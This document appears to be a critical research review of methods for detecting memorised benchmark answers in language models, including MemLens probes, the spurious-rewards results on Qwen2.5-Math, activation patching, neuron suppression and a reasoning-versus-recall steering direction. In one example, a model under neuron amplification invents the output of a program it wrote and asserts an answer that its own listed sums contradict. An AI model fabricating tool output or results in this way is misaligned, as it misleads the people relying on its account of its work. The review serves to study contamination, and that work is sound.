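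MemLens does better on reworded problems, where it flagged 63.1% of the contaminated ones, more than twice as many as perplexity, with few false alarms. Lan and colleagues also found that rewording defeats detectors based on perplexity. When they paraphrased the MATH problems, one such detector's contamination score for Qwen2.5-Math fell from 0.73 to 0.19. The output-distribution method flagged almost as many reworded problems as MemLens, but it also flagged 45.3% of the clean ones. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) reports that the output-distribution method did no better than chance on small models after three rounds of light training on test problems, although perplexity still detected the contamination.

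Weaker recall of altered problems doesn't explain how the results vary between models. For Qwen3-8B, MemLens flagged more contaminated problems after rewording (93.1%) than before (87.5%). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it flagged more in French (64.2%) than in reworded English (56.2%), but for the closely related Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged only 20.0% in French.

All these rates may also be too high for new data. He and colleagues set aside 20% of the problems for validation and used them to choose the best version of the classifier. They describe no separate test set, don't give the number of problems, and don't say whether they kept reworded copies of the training problems out of the evaluation.

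### Is it detecting memory or success?

The exact-answer method flags 100% of the contaminated problems because He and colleagues chose them by the same rule. Its false-alarm rate is the share of clean problems that the model answered correctly, 11.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. So in this data, the model answered all the contaminated problems correctly and most of the clean ones incorrectly.

A probe that detected only whether the model was about to answer correctly would look like an excellent contamination detector. He and colleagues set MemLens's threshold using Youden's $J$, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the original wording, checking whether the model's answer was right gives a higher $J$ than MemLens for three of the four models.

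| Model | $J$ for MemLens | $J$ for checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.8 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7 | 85.8 |

The results on reworded problems suggest that MemLens detects more than whether the model will answer correctly. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 16.7% of the reworded contaminated problems correctly, but MemLens flagged 63.1% of them, so at least 46% were flagged and answered incorrectly. A trace of memory might survive a rewording that stops the model from producing the answer. But a problem's subject and the kind of answer it requires also survive rewording, and either could keep the classifier's score high.

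The fall in accuracy from 100% to 16.7% on the contaminated problems doesn't by itself prove recall, even though rewording shouldn't matter to a model that works out its answers. Accuracy on the clean problems also fell, from 11.6% to 3.7%, a loss of about two thirds compared with five sixths for the contaminated ones. Immediate answers from a model of this size seem to be easily upset by rewording, whether or not it has seen the problem. He and colleagues had also selected the contaminated problems because the model answered them correctly in one particular wording, so some loss was likely with any other.

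### Training a model on the clean problems

To test whether memorisation causes the pattern, He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of clean problems, going through them 32 times, and applied the existing classifier before and after. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction,

$$W' = W + 2BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. A larger rank $r$ gives the correction more capacity to store the problems.

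| Rank $r$ | Answered correctly | Flagged by MemLens |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 32 | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 128 | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

This is the best evidence for MemLens. The problems and the classifier stayed the same and only the model changed, so differences in subject, date or source can't explain the rise. The first row also suggests that MemLens doesn't just detect correct answers, since the original model answered 17.8% of these problems correctly and MemLens flagged only 2.2%. But the 2.2% could be artificially low if the classifier was trained on these problems as examples of clean ones, and He and colleagues don't say whether it was.

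They conclude that the rise must come from memorising the problems, but the extra training could have changed the model in other ways. A model trained 32 times on a small set of problems may commit to a digit sooner on any problem. He and colleagues note that one digit tended to dominate early even when it was wrong, which fits such a general change better than retrieval of a stored answer. They could have checked by training the model on a random half of the problems and comparing the two halves. If training also made MemLens flag the untrained half more often, MemLens would be detecting the extra training rather than memory of particular problems.

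MemLens also missed many problems that the model had learned. At the highest rank, the model answered 78.5% correctly and MemLens flagged 45.1%, so at least a third of the problems were answered correctly but not flagged. All the problems were in the extra training data, so 45.1% is the detection rate on problems known to be contaminated. For the same model, the rate was 95.7% on problems that He and colleagues had only labelled as contaminated. The gap may arise because memory stored by LoRA looks different from memory formed in the original training. But it would also be expected if much of the 95.7% came from differences between the two groups of problems, which don't help the classifier when the problems stay the same.

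Thirty-two passes is also a lot of exposure, so these results give little idea of how well MemLens would work on a contest problem that a model had seen only once or twice.

### Do memorised answers appear early?

He and colleagues first expected the model to settle on the right digit in early layers for contaminated problems and in later layers for clean ones. They found this to be "an oversimplification", because several digits often remained likely candidates across the layers, so they let the network learn from the whole pattern. They still describe early commitment as typical of contaminated problems, with one digit becoming dominant within the first ten layers. That description uses averages over only the problems that MemLens classified correctly, which leaves out the cases that didn't fit.

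They also retrained the classifier on part of the stack and reported its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged problems that are contaminated) with the detection rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, F1 was 68.7% with the first third of the layers, 81.4% with the first half and 95.2% with all of them. He and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that early layers hold strong cues. But if they calculated F1 on the same problems as the main results, the published rates imply that about 52% of those problems were contaminated. Flagging every problem would then give

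$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.52}{1+0.52}\approx 68\%,$$

so the first third of the layers told the classifier almost nothing. For Llama the early layers did somewhat better, with an F1 of 64.5% against about 57% for flagging everything. In both models, most of the information that separated the groups came from later layers.

Other work with the logit lens also points to later layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compared text that models had memorised with text they hadn't. In both cases the probability of the next token rose slowly and then jumped at a similar point in the later layers, though by then it was much higher for memorised text, often by more than 0.5. That study used ordinary text rather than answers to mathematics problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) places the retrieval of answers in Qwen2.5-Math around layers 18 to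 23.

### Polygons and multiple-choice questions

He and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden memorisation with a question about the smallest rotation that maps a regular pentagon onto itself. The model answered 72 degrees, both when given the full question and when given only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry". They consider this a strong sign of recall, but the keywords are enough to calculate $360/5=72$.

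The other two examples look even more like calculation. When He and colleagues replaced the pentagon with a hexagon, the model answered 60 degrees. For a "regular 4.5-sided polygon", which doesn't exist in the ordinary sense, it divided 360 by 4.5 and answered 80. A model repeating a stored answer would have given 72. The correct response was to reject the question, and He and colleagues are right to call this pattern matching. But the model applied a remembered formula to a new number, which counts as deriving the answer under the definitions used here.

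He and colleagues also applied the classifier they had trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and it flagged 94.9% of them. The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and they suggest that much of its success on MMLU may come from recall. MMLU is old and widely copied, so heavy contamination is plausible. However, a classifier trained to separate problems the model mostly answered correctly from ones it mostly got wrong would produce the same accuracy gap even if the model had memorized nothing. MemLens's false-alarm rate on MMLU is also unknown, because there was no comparison set of similar questions that the model couldn't have seen.

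As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of MemLens. An obvious next test would be to change the numbers in the problems, as Lan and colleagues do, because He and colleagues' altered problems all kept the original numbers and therefore the original answers. If MemLens detects stored answers, it should flag the original problems much more often than the changed versions, but if it responds to the type of problem, it should flag both about equally.

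## Can the retrieval of a memorised answer be located and suppressed inside a model?

MemLens only reads a model's hidden states. Other researchers have intervened on a model's activations or weights to see whether its answers change, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. The most detailed experiments of this kind on competition mathematics were designed to explain why random rewards raise Qwen's score on MATH-500.

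### Better scores from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, which was separate from the training problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns it | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The answer matches the known one. | +29.1 points |
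| Majority vote | The answer matches the commonest of 64 answers that the model gave before training. | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | The answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong. | +24.1 |
| Random | Nothing: every attempt has a 50% chance of a reward. | +21.4 |
| Format | The response puts an answer in a box. | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse. The results also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

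A random reward contains no information about mathematics, but it can still strengthen a model's existing tendencies. The training algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores updates that would move it further out but still applies those that move it back. Wu and colleagues work through two cases. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can rise above 0.6 or fall below 0.4, and the algorithm moves it back from either side. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to exceed the range, which is impossible, so the net effect can only be to raise its probability.

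Researchers disagree about which tendency random rewards strengthen in Qwen. Wu and colleagues think it is the recall of memorised answers. Shao and colleagues point to a habit of writing Python code as part of a solution without running it, which rose from 65% of solutions to over 90%. Before the training, solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have brought overall accuracy to

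$$0.9\times60.9\%+0.1\times28.0\%\approx57.6\%,$$

a gain of about 8 points out of the 21.4. The habit could explain the rest only if the solutions with code also got better.

A more mundane explanation is that the model may have learned to cope with the chat format. After training with random rewards, it scored about 71%, no better than the original model without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model should at least beat what ordinary prompting already achieves before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved. *Mirage or Method?* links such odd training results to whether the original model can already solve the task within several attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, also cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect on likely tokens too weak to matter. The review treats the question as open.

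### Which answers count as leaked

Yan, Li and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, started from the contamination explanation and tried to find where in the network the retrieval happens. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They labelled a problem as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the trained one got it right, and as stable if both got it right. They treated answers to leaked problems as recalled and answers to stable ones as reasoned.

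Neither label records what caused an answer. The original model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words, so it may have recalled some of the stable answers too. For some leaked problems, the model may only have needed to learn the format, which is how Yan and colleagues explain the gains on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated test. Chance also affects the labels if the model picks its tokens at random. A problem that each version solves half the time has a one in four chance of being labelled leaked, even if the training made no difference to it.

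They also count Minerva Math as contaminated because accuracy on it rose sharply, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of its problems from their opening words.

Yan and colleagues' first evidence comes from perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. When Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the right answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem statement, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They conclude that Qwen was gaining a shortcut to stored answers and losing some of its general command of language as a result.

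The fall is surprising, because rewarding a model only for wrong answers gives it no obvious reason to assign the right ones a higher probability. The model must already have been able to produce the right answers, but it could have done so either by working them out or by recalling them. The rise is less informative, since this training adjusts only what the model writes, and the model's predictions of problem statements can change for many reasons.

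### Following an answer through the layers

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the original model answers 42 to the AIME problem whose correct answer is 70, and the trained model answers correctly. A researcher runs the original model up to layer 19, replaces the output of that layer's feedforward block with the trained model's output from the same block, and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to 70, the copied activations contained enough information to correct it.

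Patching feedforward blocks recovered more right answers than patching attention blocks. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 of the 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues call layers 18 to 20 the functional anchor and believe these layers trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer. They call the layers from 21 onwards structural adapters. The training had changed the effect of the feedforward blocks most in these later layers, but patching there recovered less, so the researchers think these layers convert the signal into a usable form and don't store answers.

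A derived answer also has to pass through the middle layers, so patching can show where the trained model's answer becomes available but not how the model got it. Yan and colleagues found no middle-layer peak in Llama and OLMo, and take this as confirmation that the peak reflects contamination. But those models had hardly improved, so patching had little to recover. A better control would be a Qwen model that had improved on problems it could not have seen, such as the arithmetic that Wu and colleagues generated. If patching that model also produced a peak at layers 18–20, the peak would not be specific to memorised answers.

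The logit lens can trace a single answer through a model's layers. One MATH-500 problem asks for $a+b$, where $a<x<b$ is the solution of $-4<2(x-1)<8$. The solution is $-1<x<5$, so the answer is 4. In a successful run, a signal for "4" appeared around layer 19 and weakened at layers 21–22. The feedforward block at layer 23 then added "4" strongly, and it remained the top prediction until the output. In a failed run, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, and although the blocks at layers 23–25 still pushed towards "4", the model answered "3". Yan and colleagues conclude that the later blocks hold the memorised answer and that the strength of the earlier signal determines whether the model uses it.

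The written solutions make this example less convincing. In the successful run, the model solves the inequality correctly and writes $-1+5=4$ before giving its final answer. If the lens reading comes from the final answer, the model only had to copy a number from its own text. In the failed run, it adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, gets $-1$ and 4, and adds them to make 3. The push towards "4" could come from a stored answer, from a correct internal calculation that gave a different result from the text, or from the 4 that the model had just written as its upper bound.

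The researchers then trained a linear probe at each layer to separate leaked problems from stable ones, and its AUC was highest at layer 20. They also compared how the two groups' hidden states changed from one layer to the next, and found the largest difference at layers 18–20. These comparisons avoid one weakness of MemLens, because the trained model answers both groups correctly. But the original model failed on every leaked problem, so those problems are probably harder, and a probe that detects difficulty could also peak at layer 20.

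### Undoing the training in a few layers

To test whether the model depends on these layers, Yan and colleagues put the original feedforward weights back into the trained model, a few layers at a time. The table shows accuracy on the leaked problems.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
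| Original | 78% | 50% |

On MATH-500, restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points that separate the trained model from the original. This is better evidence than a probe's AUC because it shows that the changes in these layers affect the answers. The evidence that these layers are special is weaker. Restoring two layers removed 6 points, or 3 a layer, compared with 4 a layer for layers 18–20. On Minerva Math, one restoration removed a little over 5 points a layer and the other removed 5. Every percentage is an even number, which would fit groups of 50 problems. If so, the two restorations on MATH-500 differ by three answers.

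The reverse experiment kept the trained weights in a few layers and restored the original weights in all the others. On Minerva Math, a model with trained weights only in layers 18–22 scored 46%, less than the original model's 50%. The training's effect therefore can't lie in these layers alone, and Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as partly distributed.

Replacing layers 18–20 with random weights reduced accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems to 34%. The researchers take this as evidence that the layers are critical for retrieval. But random weights in three consecutive layers would also disrupt calculation, reading and the writing of a coherent solution. The result would be informative only if compared with the effect of the same damage to three other layers, or with the effect of this damage on problems whose answers the model must derive.

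Restoring the original weights barely changed accuracy on the stable problems, which Yan and colleagues interpret as evidence that genuine reasoning doesn't depend on these layers. But this result follows largely from how the problems were labelled. Both versions of the model get the stable problems right, so a mixture of the two probably will too. The original model got the leaked problems wrong, so moving the weights back towards the original should make the model miss some of them again.

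On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the problems that changed from wrong to right stayed at 70% in every condition. If those gains are unrelated to memory, this suggests that the layers matter only for contaminated problems. But the group must be very small, because the trained model answers only 21 of the 100 LiveMathBench problems correctly in another experiment. The stable problems on this test were also more sensitive than the changed ones, the opposite of the pattern on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues attribute this reversal to differences between the two groups of problems, but such differences could also explain the MATH-500 pattern.

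### Why the original model scores 78% on problems it got wrong

By definition, the original model had failed on every leaked problem, so its score in the table should be zero. Yan and colleagues attribute the 78% to contamination before the reward training. Such contamination might explain how the model can answer these problems, but not why it got all of them wrong when the researchers assigned the labels.

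A change of format between the two tests would be enough to explain the result. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, dropping the chat format raised the original model's score on MATH-500 from 253 problems to 361, so at least 108 answers went from wrong to right without any training. That is more than the 100 problems that make up 78% of the leaked group in a later experiment, which has 128 MATH-500 problems. Random choice of tokens could also have contributed.

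The original model could already answer most of the leaked problems under slightly different conditions. The reward training may have taught it to give those answers in the required format, and part of that adjustment may have taken place in layers 18–20. The answers could still be memorised, but in that case the intervention doesn't isolate the memory.

The labels for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, have the same problem. Yan and colleagues identified 38 leaked problems, all of which the trained model should get right, but it got only 15 right (39.5%). Restoring layers 18–20 cut this to one, and keeping only the trained layers 21–22 cut it to none. Accuracy also fell in the larger model, but much less steeply.

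The evidence beyond these two models is mixed. Qwen3-8B improved under spurious rewards and had a similar logit-lens pattern in one example, but patching found no peak in its middle layers. The training affected its feedforward blocks most at layer 33. Yan and colleagues think Qwen3-8B relies less on contamination, and they limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family.

### Turning neurons up and down

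A more precise intervention changes single neurons. The output of a feedforward block is a sum,

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i k_i\,w_i,$$

in which each neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $w_i$, and $k_i$ determines how strongly it does so for the current input. Yan and colleagues selected ten neurons in a layer and multiplied their $k_i$ by a factor $\alpha$. A value of 0.2 suppresses the neurons and a value of 3 amplifies them.

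To choose the neurons, they scored each one by

$$s_i=|k_i|\,(1+\lambda\,o_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the share of the right answer's tokens that are among the ten tokens the neuron promotes most, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. At layer 18, suppression lowered accuracy on the contaminated test sets by 3.8 points and amplification raised it by 4.4. At layer 25, every change lowered it. On the uncontaminated set, the changes had no consistent effect.

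The method uses the right answer to select neurons that promote its tokens, so amplifying them should help whether or not the model has stored the answer. The result on the uncontaminated set counts against this explanation of the gain, because amplification should have helped there too. But the effects are small, and the fuller results, covering all 28 layers, look noisy. Accuracies range from 32.5% to 57.5% in steps of 2.5 points, which is consistent with a test set of 40 problems. With so few problems, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 8 points.

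### Suppressing only the suspicious answers

Suppressing these neurons on every problem would be undesirable in practice, so Yan and colleagues built an audit that does so selectively. A linear probe reads the hidden state at layer 19 and gives each problem a leakage score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the audit halves the activity of the 50 neurons in that layer with the most influence on the probe, and the model answers again. If a correct answer becomes wrong, they conclude that the original answer depended on the shortcut. They set the threshold so that only about 1% of control problems would exceed it.

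| Test set | Problems flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked MATH-500 problems | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The audit comes closer than any probe to testing whether a model would have been right without its memory of a problem. Halving the activity of the 50 neurons removed the right answer for 19 of the leaked problems, but 60 of the 79 flagged answers stayed correct. The model may have derived those 60 answers, it may have stored them in a way that doesn't depend on the 50 neurons, or the halving may have been too mild. The 19 lost answers make up 15% of the leaked group, so the audit leaves most of the suspicious gain unexplained.

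The reported significance of the drop, $p=3.81\times10^{-6}$, is also less impressive than it looks. The test asks whether more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. As every answer in the group was right to begin with, none could change in the other direction, and any disturbance that cost 19 answers would give

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{19}\approx3.81\times10^{-6}.$$

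The trained model would probably lose fewer correct answers if it were rerun without any intervention, since it scored 98% on leaked MATH-500 problems in the restoration experiment. A comparison with 50 other equally active neurons is missing. If halving those made the model lose only two or three correct answers, the 19 losses would be good evidence that the probe had found something the model needed for these problems.

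The researchers didn't suppress neurons on any problem from the fresh tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so accuracy there could not change. The unchanged accuracy is therefore no evidence that suppression leaves reasoning intact. To test for side effects, the researchers would have to suppress the same neurons on problems that the probe doesn't flag.

The absence of flags is more interesting, but the probe may only be responding to features of MATH-500 itself. Its problems are shorter and easier than the AIME's, and they share a style with the thousands of MATH training problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. A probe could flag a problem as belonging to MATH without detecting whether the model has stored its answer. Testing the probe on new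 problems in the same style, or on old ones with changed numbers, would separate the two possibilities. Counting flags on stable MATH-500 problems would also help, because the audit's results include only the leaked ones.

### Are the solutions to leaked problems unsound?

If spurious rewards make a model retrieve answers without working them out, its solutions to leaked problems should contain more miracle steps than its solutions to stable ones. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues graded the solutions to test this. Both papers print examples, most of them sound. Besides the solution to the inequality, Yan and colleagues print Qwen's correct and validly argued solutions to two other easy problems: solving $2^8=4^x$ for $x$, and finding the largest possible remainder when someone divides pencils equally among three bags. Wu and colleagues looked at several problems that Qwen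 answered correctly, some of them from an incomplete statement, and found coherent chains of reasoning. They suspect that the training data contained the problems with full solutions, in which case a model could recall a sound argument along with the answer.

One example does fit the link between recall and unsound solutions. The problem asks for

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{F_{n+1}}{F_nF_{n+2}},$$

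where $F_n$ is the $n$th Fibonacci number. Since $F_{n+1}=F_{n+2}-F_n$, each term equals $\frac{1}{F_n}-\frac{1}{F_{n+2}}$. Almost everything cancels, which leaves $\frac{1}{F_1}+\frac{1}{F_2}=2$. With the selected neurons suppressed, the model answered 3. With the neurons amplified, it wrote a program, made up the program's output and listed partial sums that rose to 2.519. It then declared that the sums approach 2. All the terms are positive, so a sum that has passed 2 can't come back down to it. The model had reached the right answer against its own numbers, and in the logit lens "2" appeared only in the last two layers.

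The intervention seems to have produced a miracle step, but this may not be evidence of recall, because Yan and colleagues chose the neurons partly for promoting the tokens of the right answer. Amplifying neurons that promote "2" could make the model write "2" even if it had never seen the problem. A useful control would be to amplify neurons that promote a wrong answer, such as 5. If the model then ended on 5 just as readily, the jump to 2 would not be evidence of memorisation.

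The audit's existing data could support a larger test. Annotators who didn't know the results could grade the original solutions to the 79 flagged problems. If the solutions to the 19 problems whose answers disappeared under suppression contained more miracle steps than those to the 60 whose answers remained, this would connect unsound solutions to a mechanism inside the model.

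## Is there one direction inside a model that separates reasoning from recall?

Yan and colleagues looked for the retrieval of particular answers in a few layers of one model. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that language models switch between reasoning and memorisation, and that a single direction in the hidden states controls the balance. They found a direction that separates questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recall very well, and shifting a model's hidden states along it changes how many questions the model gets right. But a model can recall the answer to a question that calls for reasoning, so we can't tell from the kind of question how the model reached its answer.

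### Subtracting one average from another

The method is called difference in means. The researchers record a model's hidden state $h(x)$ at the last token of each question $x$, at one layer. They average these states over a set $R$ of reasoning-heavy questions and a set $M$ of recall-heavy ones, and subtract:

$$r=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}h(x).$$

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. Two reasoning-heavy questions have the states $(3,5)$ and $(5,3)$, which average $(4,4)$. Two recall-heavy ones have $(0,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which average $(1,0)$. The direction is the difference between these averages, $r=(3,4)$. Its length is 5, so the unit vector is $(0.6,0.8)$. The dot product of each state with this vector gives the question's position along the direction. The reasoning-heavy questions are at 5.8 and 5.4 and the recall-heavy ones at 0.8 and 0.4,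 so a threshold at 3.1, halfway between the projected averages, separates the two groups.

Steering means adding a multiple of $r$ to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h'=h+\alpha r.$$

A new question with the state $(2,1)$ is at position 2.0, on the recall side. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ moves its state to $(3.5,3)$ and its position to 4.5, on the reasoning side. A negative $\alpha$ moves the state toward the recall side.

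Hong and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, each before and after instruction training. Their reasoning-heavy questions came from GSM8K, its translated version MGSM, and part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The recall-heavy questions came from the rest of MMLU-Pro, the humanities part of the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things. They divided MMLU-Pro by having OpenAI's GPT-4o score each question from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning), with the cutoff at 0.5.

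Questions with higher GPT-4o scores tended to lie further towards the reasoning end, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral. Programming tasks, which the researchers expected to need both reasoning and recall, lay near the boundary.

### A label for the question, not for the answer

GPT-4o's instructions are to add 0.5 to the score if a question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. One worked example is a legal question about a neighbour's claim for damages. It gets 0.35, on the recall side, because it belongs to the humanities, even though it is described as needing several steps of reasoning. The score therefore partly measures how mathematical a question is.

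Three of the researchers also scored 100 questions, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's. They followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the instructions as intended, but not that the instructions measure reasoning.

The larger problem is that the labels depend on which dataset a problem comes from, not on how the model answers it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) draws its reasoning group from MATH-500 and GSM8K. Suppose a model has stored the answer, 7, to the MATH-500 problem about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and outputs it. The problem would still count as reasoning. If a model recalls the answers to 40 of 100 such problems and derives the other 60, a direction that puts all 100 on the reasoning side is perfectly accurate by these labels but doesn't distinguish the recalled answers from the derived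 ones.

Nabi calls the other group "factual recall" rather than memorisation, and notes that a model may infer some facts and may use memorised templates to solve some reasoning problems. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as failing on altered versions of a familiar problem. They leave open whether this is the same as depending on a particular training example, which is what this report means by recall.

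Measures of how hidden states change during an answer have the same limitation. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) found that reasoning models' hidden states moved more from token to token during correct answers than during incorrect ones. The difference was large in mathematics and physics and small in history and law. This is again a comparison between subjects rather than between recalled and derived answers within one subject.

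### How much length and vocabulary explain

If the labels follow the kind of question, a classifier given only the text should do well too. Nabi tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Nabi first compared MATH-500 with PopQA, but prompt length alone separated the two groups almost perfectly because the mathematics problems were much longer. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20. Nabi then added GSM8K and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and chose 200 questions for each group so that the groups had similar distributions of length.

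| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length, before matching | 96.5% | 0.994 |
| Prompt length, after matching | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Word counts, after matching | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Position along one direction, after matching | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| The whole hidden state, after matching | 99.75% | 1.00 |

The word counts, which give rarer words more weight, misclassified 16 of the 400 questions, and the single direction misclassified one. Nabi concludes that the hidden states contain more information about the two groups than the vocabulary does. That is probably true, but the extra information may not be about reasoning. A language model can recognise a question's topic from its phrasing and word order, which word counts ignore.

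The direction's AUC was already about 0.992 after the first of the 28 layers. One layer can do little towards solving a MATH-500 problem, but it can collect information about the words in the prompt. A classifier trained on random labels scored 0.48, which rules out label memorisation as the explanation, but the probe could still be relying on differences in vocabulary.

Nabi also argues that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional, because using all 1,024 numbers did not improve on the single direction. But the single direction already had an AUC of 1.00, so no improvement was possible. A harder comparison, such as recalled against derived answers to problems of the same type, would better test whether one direction is enough.

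Hong and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the vocabulary objection. In their data, the same direction separates the groups in English and Chinese, in multiple-choice and open questions, and across subjects. Shared words can't explain all of that, but similarities in what the questions in each group require could. A school arithmetic problem requires a calculation in any language, so a direction that represents whether a question needs a calculation would produce the same pattern.

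### What steering adds

Even if the direction represents the kind of question, the model might still use it to decide how to answer. Steering can test this. Hong and colleagues steered the models towards reasoning on the reasoning-heavy sets and towards recall on the others, choosing the strength $\alpha$ on separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering for the models without instruction training.

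| Model | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro (recall) | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5% | 49.0 → 53.1% | 41.1 → 48.3% | 33.4 → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7% | 61.9 → 63.5% | 37.5 → 50.1% | 29.2 → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7% | 35.1 → 36.2% | 37.8 → 43.6% | 30.1 → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5% | 11.5 → 12.3% | 19.4 → 25.0% | 19.2 → 20.1% |

On MGSM and C-Eval, the gains ranged from 0 to 6.1 points.

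The best evidence for their account is that, in all four models, accuracy on GSM8K rose as $\alpha$ increased from zero, while accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro rose as $\alpha$ decreased. A general disturbance of the hidden states would be unlikely to have these opposite effects. The direction therefore seems to affect how the models answer, which no probe could have shown.

One of their examples suggests how. The problem is to find the speed of a sound wave of frequency $4f$ if one of frequency $f$ travels at speed $v$. Llama reasoned that the wavelength is divided by four, concluded that the speed is also divided by four, and answered $v/4$. Pushed towards recall, it wrote that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency and answered $v$. The push replaced a bad calculation with a known fact of general physics rather than a stored answer to this question.

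The direction could also work by changing how much a model writes. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports directions that control how long a model reasons and are present as soon as it has read the question. *ChainSearch* (2026) cites work in which steering a model towards habits such as reflection raised accuracy, although the directions represented the habits and not correctness. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, models could write at most 200 tokens, so steering that made a model answer sooner might raise its score without improving its reasoning. The gains averaged almost 8 points on both halves of MMLU-Pro, but only about 2 on GSM8K and 1 on PopQA, so MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice format may explain part of its gains.

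A comparison with random directions of the same length would help, but Hong and colleagues don't report one. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied vectors of this kind, extracted from MMLU-Pro, to questions about idioms. In one set of tests, it hardly mattered whether the vectors pushed the model towards memorisation or reasoning, since both improved results by no more than 1.7 points.

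The missing comparison also matters for a smaller experiment with 184 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama had answered all of them wrong, and its hidden states lay on the opposite side from the one GPT-4o's label indicated. Moving the states to the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Since accuracy started at 0, any disturbance could only raise it, and random guessing among ten options would give about 10%.

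The experiment closest to competition mathematics uses GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, made by changing numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. A slight push raised accuracy on GSM8K a little. They suggest that the models had memorised some of GSM8K, since a model should still be able to recall a stored answer when a push disrupts its calculation.

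We would expect this result if the model were recalling answers, and unlike the labels, this comparison holds the kind of question constant. However, the altered problems may also be harder, in which case any disturbance would hurt performance on them more. Repeating the test with GSM1k, the newer set written to match GSM8K, would come closer to separating the two explanations.

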